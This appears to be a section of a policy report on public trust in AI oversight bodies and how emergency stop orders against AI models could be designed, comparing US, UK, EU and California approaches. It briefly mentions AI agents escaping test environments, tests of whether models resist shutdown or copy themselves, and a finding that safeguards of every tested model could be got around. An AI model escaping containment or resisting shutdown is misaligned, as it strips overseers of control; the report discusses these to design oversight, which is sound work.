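The health research organisation KFF has polled Americans on how much they trust the CDC for reliable information about vaccines. In September 2023, 63% trusted it at least a fair amount. The share was 57% in July 2025, 50% in September 2025 and 47% in January 2026. Part of the fall came before the change of leadership, and the new vaccine policies came at the same time as the dismissals, so the polls can't isolate the effect of political control.

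More than eight in ten Democrats trusted the CDC in 2023, compared with about four in ten Republicans. Trust among Democrats fell to 64% by September 2025 and 55% by January 2026. Trust among Republicans was 43% in January 2026, barely higher than in 2023, even though a president of their own party had replaced the leaders they distrusted.

An institution's new leaders can lose one group's trust much faster than they can gain another's. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' trust in the CDC shrank from more than 40 points to 12, but only because Democrats lost trust. Republicans who had turned against the CDC during the pandemic may have been angry with the institution as well as its leaders. Some may also have noticed that doctors' organisations opposed the new policies.

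Some Democratic states also stopped relying on the agency. In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii jointly issued their own vaccine recommendations. If a federal AI agency lost one party's trust, states run by that party might likewise set their own conditions for AI models, and companies would face several authorities instead of one.

KFF asked about reliable information, so its figures measure trust rather than legitimacy. People who stopped believing the CDC's advice may still have wanted a national agency to give such advice.

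### The government's AI bodies in December 2026

The US government's main AI testing centre has little protection from political control, and its name has changed as a result. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred name for AI, "Super Intelligence".

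Its leadership has changed almost as often. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader in November. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

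The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more influence and money. They could both be right, but the Supreme Court's argument depends on clear responsibility, which an informal reporting line does not provide.

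Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. He is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator who, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), has no background in technology. The other leaders are the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. The president can dismiss all four at will, including the FTC chairman, whose job the law protected until June.

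According to the announcement quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force's main purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, and it must also protect Americans' interests. Clayton said that being first would itself help the country deal with the risks. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend the federal government's role in overseeing AI. The group will also review how agencies learn of AI breaches and how they could respond under existing powers. Because the Force must both keep America ahead in AI and judge the dangers of doing so, it resembles the Japanese ministry that promoted and regulated nuclear power.

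The Force has no known power to issue stop orders, but its members run agencies that can act against companies. It may also gain influence over prosecutions. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November, partly to work with the Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that prosecutors should notify the department's task force, if it asks, when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. This could prevent duplicated work or give political appointees a chance to protect a company.

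On 3 December members of the Force met the companies that had signed the White House accord on self-policing. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim to hold the first meetings of their board compliance committees by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, so the government relied on persuasion to get these dates.

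Britain's AI Security Institute is also part of a government department, the one responsible for science and technology. It has no statute of its own and relies on developers' consent to test unreleased models. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They or their successors could change its mandate again or close it without asking Parliament. Even so, the institute is more independent in practice than its legal position suggests. It has a much larger budget than the American centre and has continued to publish unflattering results, including a finding that it could get around the safeguards of every model it tested.

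The European Union's AI Office has by far the strongest powers of the four. The European Commission set it up in 2024 as part of its own administration, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The office's head is a Commission official with no special protection, but EU treaties forbid the Commission from taking instructions from any national government, so no single prime minister can dismiss the people in charge. The greater risk comes from inside the Commission, which also wants to attract AI investment and has to negotiate trade with the United States.

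| | CAISSI, United States | Super Intelligence Force, United States | AI Security Institute, UK | AI Office, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | Commerce Department | White House | Science and technology ministry | European Commission |
| Leadership | Acting head since July 2026 | Four presidential appointees | Civil servant | Commission official |
| Funding | $10 million a year | No budget in the announcement | Roughly $80 million a year, from the ministry | Commission budget |
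| Powers | Tests models by agreement | Coordinates and recommends | Tests models by agreement | Investigates; the Commission can fine developers and issue stop orders |
| Changes of name | Two since June 2025 | New in October 2026 | One, in February 2025 | None |
| Own legal protection | None | None | None | None, but the Commission is independent of national governments |

None of the four has the protection that American commissioners had before *Slaughter*. No known survey has measured how the changes at these bodies affected public trust, and most people have probably never heard of them.

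### When trust changes sides and when it disappears

If the two parties have about equal numbers of supporters, the change in overall trust is roughly the average of the changes in each. For example, Pew found that confidence in the government as an AI regulator fell 20 points among Democrats and rose 9 points among Republicans. These average out to a loss of 5.5 points, close to the 5 points that Pew found among all adults. The gain among Republicans offset nearly half of the loss among Democrats, whereas almost none of the Democrats' loss of trust in the CDC was offset in this way.

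The difference probably arose because people were judging different things. Answers about AI partly reflected views of the president in charge, and that kind of trust can shift from one party's supporters to the other's after an election. The CDC had a long record, and its new leaders reversed advice that doctors had given for years. Democrats could point to specific changes, and many Republicans had grievances that a new director did not resolve. Political control seems most likely to destroy trust when it visibly changes an expert body's findings and other experts reject the new ones.

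Trust can decline in both parties over time even if each change of power raises it in one of them. Suppose each change of party in the White House lowered confidence by 20 points on the losing side and raised it by 9 on the winning side, as in the Pew figures. After two changes, each party would have lost once and won once, and both would be 11 points less confident than at the start. Two surveys can't establish such a pattern, but the example shows why a president should not count on his successor to restore lost trust.

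For AI, the most dangerous case may be a reversal in which a new president's appointees clear a model that their predecessors stopped. If neither side had published its tests, voters of both parties would have good reason to conclude that the evidence had never mattered. Critics already suspected favouritism behind the Fable 5 order. An agency that published its tests before the election would make such a reversal harder to carry out, but easier to defend if the evidence had changed.

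## Procedures that make a stop order acceptable

Even if the president can dismiss an agency's leaders at will, Congress can tell the agency how to issue its orders. Rules can cover the published criteria that trigger a stop order, the evidence, the notice, the choice of measure, the written reasons, the appeal, the expiry date and a report afterwards. Lawyers value such rules because they limit abuse of power. The rules may also make people more willing to accept an order they dislike, but the evidence for this is weaker than supporters of fair procedure often suggest.

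### Does fair procedure win over the losers?

The psychologist Tom Tyler did most to establish that people care how an authority treats them as well as what they get from it. For his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and the courts, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought officials had treated them fairly considered the police and courts more legitimate, and fair treatment mattered more than whether they had won or lost. According to Tyler, people feel fairly treated when they can tell their side and when officials apply the rules neutrally, show respect and seem to mean well. Abiri relies on this research to argue that people more readily accept even decisions that go against them if they get reasons they can understand.

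In 2001 Jason Colquitt and his colleagues combined 183 studies of fairness at work and found a strong correlation, about 0.6, between employees' trust and their sense that procedures were fair. This doesn't prove that fair procedures create trust, because someone who already likes the police, for example, will probably remember an ambiguous encounter as fair. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep raised this objection in a 2017 review of research on policing, and found little evidence that changing how officials behave would change how much people obey the law.

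Experiments avoid this problem by changing the procedure. In 2013 Lorraine Mazerolle and her colleagues combined evaluations of police programmes meant to treat people more fairly. The programmes raised the odds that people were satisfied with the police or confident in them by roughly 75%. The estimated effect on legitimacy was almost as large, but it came from so few studies that the true effect could have been zero. In one trial in Queensland, drivers stopped for breath tests thought better of the police if the officers followed a script designed to be fair and respectful. In a similar trial in Scotland, drivers in the scripted group were less satisfied than the others.

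A fair hearing may turn the outrage of people who lose by a decision into grudging acceptance and still leave them much less satisfied than the winners. This would reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples in 1996 and found that fair procedure made more difference when the outcome was bad. People who get what they want seldom ask how the decision was made. In 2019, Peter Esaiasson and his colleagues reported many experiments in which getting the preferred outcome was by far the strongest influence on whether people accepted a decision.

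No known experiment has varied the procedure behind an AI stop order. Most existing studies also measured views of a single decision or satisfaction with officials, so they are weak evidence about whether people would let a body keep its powers. It seems reasonable to expect procedure to have a modest direct effect on acceptance among users who lose a model. The indirect effect could be larger, because most people will hear about an order from experts, journalists and politicians, and the experts who criticized the Fable 5 order objected mainly to how the government issued it.

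### Three designs

In response to the Fable 5 order, the Atlantic Council proposed that the Commerce Department publish criteria for restricting a model already in use, and that Congress put them into law. The government's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, would carry out safety reviews. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, could restrict a model only if the centre had made a written finding against it. An emergency order would require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm", and that finding would have to reach the House and Senate commerce and intelligence committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

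California's proposal is meant for faster emergencies. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office announced recommendations from a state agency advised by four outside experts. The state would set mandatory safety standards and could order an immediate shutdown or cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would stand while a court reviewed it, unless the developer won a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency services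 office would investigate after every order.

California does not have this power yet. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to build a "kill switch". He asked for new recommendations in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In late November he wanted lawmakers to pass his administration's draft legislation within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). That was unlikely given the legislative schedule. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli explained that all pending bills had died when the old session ended on 30 November. The new legislature would meet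 for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January, the day Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office.

CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that by the start of December four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom planned an order to prepare state agencies for laws he hoped would pass within months. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

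Article 93 of the EU AI Act, already in force, allows the European Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to correct a breach, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers products customers already have. These are formally requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents under Article 91 and test the model under Article 92.

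Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in an older EU product safety regulation. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, explain how to challenge it, and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the company afterwards and promptly review the measure. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, and is not known to have ordered any general-purpose model off the market.

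| Step | Atlantic Council proposal | California's recommendations | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Written finding of broad, ongoing harm | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing human control | Measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Who decides | The testing centre makes the finding, and BIS issues the order | State officials | European Commission |
| Notice | Published notice period of unspecified length | Immediate effect | At least ten working days, except in urgent cases |
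| Mildest measure | Threshold separating repairable bugs from emergencies | Least restrictive measure that removes the threat | General EU principle of proportionality |
| Appeal | Published process for appealing or narrowing an order | Court review while the order stands | EU courts, while the order normally stands |
| Expiry | 30 days, unless renewed with new evidence | When the imminent danger has passed | No fixed date |
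| Account afterwards | Finding sent to Congress within 48 hours of the order | Investigation after each order | No special investigation |

### Before the order takes effect

Published criteria let people check whether a body treats similar companies alike, which is the best way to address suspicions of favouritism. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the president's voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models because it relied on broad executive discretion and tried to avoid ordinary rulemaking. The scheme also used classified tests to decide which models it covered. The Atlantic Council accepts that technical details may have to stay secret, but wants the government to publish which capabilities trigger a review and how severe a danger must be. Officials can write such criteria long before an emergency, so using them delays the response very little,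 but the criteria may leave out a danger that nobody foresaw.

The most important difference between the designs is the evidence they require. If the government had to show broad, ongoing harm, it could not have stopped Fable 5, because nobody had reported an attack. But it also could not stop a truly dangerous model until the model had hurt people, which is the main thing a stop order is meant to prevent. California's focus on imminent threats suits prevention better, though lawmakers would still have to define the standard of proof carefully, because "compelling" evidence is much harder to find than credible evidence. The EU's wording is odd because the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before it can request extra safeguards on that ground, but Article 93 sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, which is the harsher step.

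A written finding from a separate body could slow down an impulsive order, but it would take hours or days. The Atlantic Council's version of this check looks weaker in December than it did in the summer. The testing centre and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, and the centre no longer publishes its assessments.

Giving a company notice and a hearing before the order takes effect is fairer, but people remain exposed to the model in the meantime. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the daily harm from leaving a dangerous model in use, and *L* the daily loss from withdrawing a harmless one. If a hearing would lead to the same final decision before or after the order, the body should act first when

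p × H > (1 − p) × L

Let *H* be the daily harm from leaving a dangerous model running, and *L* the daily loss from stopping a safe one. Suppose the model is 10% likely to be dangerous. If *H* is twenty times *L*, the expected daily harm of waiting is 2*L* and the expected daily loss from acting at once is 0.9*L*, so the body should act at once. If *H* equals *L*, the expected daily harm of waiting is only 0.1*L*, and the company should get its hearing first. Immediate orders therefore make sense for a model that could help attackers that night, but much less sense for one with an inadequate privacy notice.

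A hearing after the order still has some value. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Students who could give their opinion before the decision thought the procedure fairest, but those who could speak only after it still thought the procedure fairer than did those who never got to speak. This is encouraging for a body that has to act quickly, but it also means that it could make people feel better with a hearing that changes nothing.

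Choosing the mildest sufficient measure may do more for acceptance than any other step. If people mainly judge a decision by its outcome, the surest way to reduce resentment is to take something away from fewer of them. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) explains that California's "kill switch" would be a layered system. According to Al Bayan's *California moves to take the AI off switch from companies*, companies would have to prepare ways to halt training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access, with a full shutdown as the last resort. Independent technicians would regularly test whether a model could resist being switched off or copy itself to other servers.

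Such preparation matters because a measure that seems mild may be impossible to carry out, as was the Fable 5 letter's restriction on foreigners alone. A test in advance would have revealed the problem. Officials may also lose time if they try a mild measure and it fails.

### Once the order is in force

An AI agency often has to deliberate in private, but it could still gain acceptance by explaining its decision well. In 2014 Jenny de Fine Licht and her colleagues published experiments in which people read about invented decisions in schools. Decision-makers who met behind closed doors could increase acceptance by carefully justifying the decision afterwards. Open meetings did better only when the discussion came close to a democratic ideal. Abiri recommends short letters in plain language when an AI makes a decision with serious consequences, and users who lose a model could benefit from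 the same kind of letter.

If a finding goes only to congressional committees, legislators might catch a baseless order, but the public would still see something close to the unexplained order in the earlier Bayesian example. A public summary should at least identify the danger, the type of evidence and what the company must do to get the order lifted. The summary may take a few hours to write, and officials may have to leave out details that would help an attacker.

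Appeals give the agency some of the courts' legitimacy, but courts may be too slow to review short orders. The government lifted the Fable 5 controls only a week after a customer sued. American judges usually dismiss a case once the dispute has ended, except when the action is too brief to review in time and likely to happen again. A statute could go further and guarantee a ruling on every emergency order. Judges would also need independent technical advice, or they might defer to whichever side sounded more expert.

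Expiry dates make it harder for an emergency measure to become permanent by neglect. They may also win support, since Americans seem to prefer temporary restrictions on AI to a complete stop. The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, so a 30-day limit would not have changed it. Requiring new evidence for renewal could be a mistake in longer cases. If a company refuses to repair a proven fault, the old evidence is still good, and there may be nothing new to find. It would be more sensible to allow renewal if the agency can show that the danger remains.

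Under the American law on surface coal mining, in force since 1977, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger to the public must halt the operation without waiting for a hearing. The order lapses after 30 days unless the government holds a public hearing nearby. In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld the power to act before a hearing. An AI law could copy this procedure quite easily, although a dangerous capability is harder for an inspector to see than a collapsing slope.

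Publishing a report after a stop order does not delay the order, and it is the step most likely to show people whether the order was a false alarm. California's plan for an investigation after each use is the best of the three designs on this point, provided that the state publishes the results. The investigators will also need evidence. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws make developers report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep, so a company could delete the relevant records before anyone asked for them.

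Whoever investigates a stop order should not have helped to issue it. In American aviation, the FAA can ground an aircraft, but a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and often criticises the FAA. If California's emergency services office advised on a shutdown and then investigated it, it would be judging its own advice.

### Objections to the power and to its rules

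Publishing thresholds may help companies avoid the rules. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so a developer could stop just below that number. To address this, the Commission can also designate models below the threshold if they are equally capable. Publishing the exact test is riskier than publishing the standard. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. An AI agency could publish the level of danger it will not accept and keep the test questions secret.

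Some evidence also has to stay secret, because details of a jailbreak could help criminals and an intelligence report could expose its source. A US federal appeals court dealt with this problem after President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a US Navy site in 2012. The court ruled in 2014 that the government owed the company access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Britain goes further in some security cases by appointing lawyers with security clearance, who can see the secret evidence and challenge it for the affected person. They normally can't discuss it with that person afterwards, so this is a poor substitute for an open hearing, but it would still have been better than the verbal evidence Anthropic says it got in June.

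A third worry is that companies will stop sharing what they know if an honest disclosure can lead to a shutdown. The Atlantic Council takes this seriously and argues that the thresholds for a review should not depend on information that companies volunteer. Mandatory reporting would help. Under California's recommendations, companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report most safety incidents, and 24 hours to report imminent catastrophic risks. CalMatters adds that whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. These rules don't help if a company avoids looking for dangers, which is a good reason to require independent tests as well.

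The free expression objection is harder to answer. Londono argues that unless clear rules limit the government's power to sanction AI companies, that power endangers constitutionally protected speech. A chatbot can help people write, learn and argue about politics, and an administration could use a safety order to shut down a model whose answers it disliked. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government block newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. It is unclear how far this protection covers AI. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

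The best reply to concerns about censorship is to limit stop orders to what a model can do, such as breaking into computer systems, and forbid any based on the opinions it expresses. Court review can support that limit. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove the case there. California's recommendations would instead leave the company to go to court after the shutdown. The state could still make stop orders take effect immediately but require officials to seek a judge's approval within a few days. This would take officials some time, but it would not leave the public exposed while the judge decided.

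Newsom objected in 2024 that the vetoed bill's kill switch and other duties might hold back innovation at large companies. Narrow orders and expiry dates reduce that risk but don't remove it. Any shutdown power also has a physical limit. Al Bayan reports that California's experts acknowledged that a model already running on independent outside servers is difficult to disable. An agency would look powerless if it issued an order nobody could carry out, so it should say in advance which systems its orders can reach.

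### Who else can challenge the decision

The rights in these designs mostly belong to the company. Users may lose more than the company does, and people at risk from a model may never have dealt with the company. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public must be able to collectively challenge decisions about AI. They say this requires the ability to organise, power divided between institutions, and information from independent sources. They were writing about decisions by AI companies, but a body that stops AI systems could make the same kinds of mistake.

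Majority support for a stop order is a poor substitute for letting affected people challenge it. Cohen and Suzor note that a threat to a marginalised group may never attract the majority's attention. Suppose an agency withdraws a chatbot that blind people use to read their post. A national poll might show broad support for the order while including few of the people with most to lose. If the law allowed disability groups to ask for an exception, the agency might keep that one function running. When people have no formal way to object, they find other ways, as when activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars in protest.

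Challenging a stop order takes time and tends to favour groups that already have money and lawyers. An AI company could also fund a users' group to fight an order on its behalf. Requiring such groups to disclose their funding would help, as would allowing challenges to an emergency order only after it has taken effect.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers will sometimes fail. He cites research showing that people both rely too much on algorithms and ignore good advice from them. He also cites evidence that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is involved, even though the human may be incompetent. He proposes building distrust into the institution, an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who thought democracies earn trust because their rules assume that officials may abuse it.

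Laux proposes six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. He developed them for people who supervise AI systems under a draft of the EU AI Act, but they also suit the bodies that can stop those systems. Written reasons provide justification, and an expiry date on the agency's power works like a periodical mandate because the agency has to seek renewal. Separating the testers from the officials who issue orders limits the competence of each. Court review and a published report provide justiciability, accountability and transparency.

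The three designs give the least attention to the principle of collective decisions. The Commission decides major questions collectively, but a single cabinet secretary signed the Fable 5 letter. A proposed ballot initiative in California, summarised by the California Legislative Analyst's Office, would instead give a commission the power to issue emergency orders. Several members are harder to bribe or bully than one official, but they take longer to reach a decision. The Italian data protection authority's urgency rule is a workable compromise, because one person can sign an order at once and the board confirms it later.

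Nearly all these safeguards restrain a body when it acts, but many Americans are more afraid that it will do nothing. The EU's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but the Commission does not have to restrict the model in response. A captured or intimidated body would find it harder to ignore a warning if it had to publish its reasons for leaving the model on the market by a set deadline, and if outsiders could challenge those reasons.
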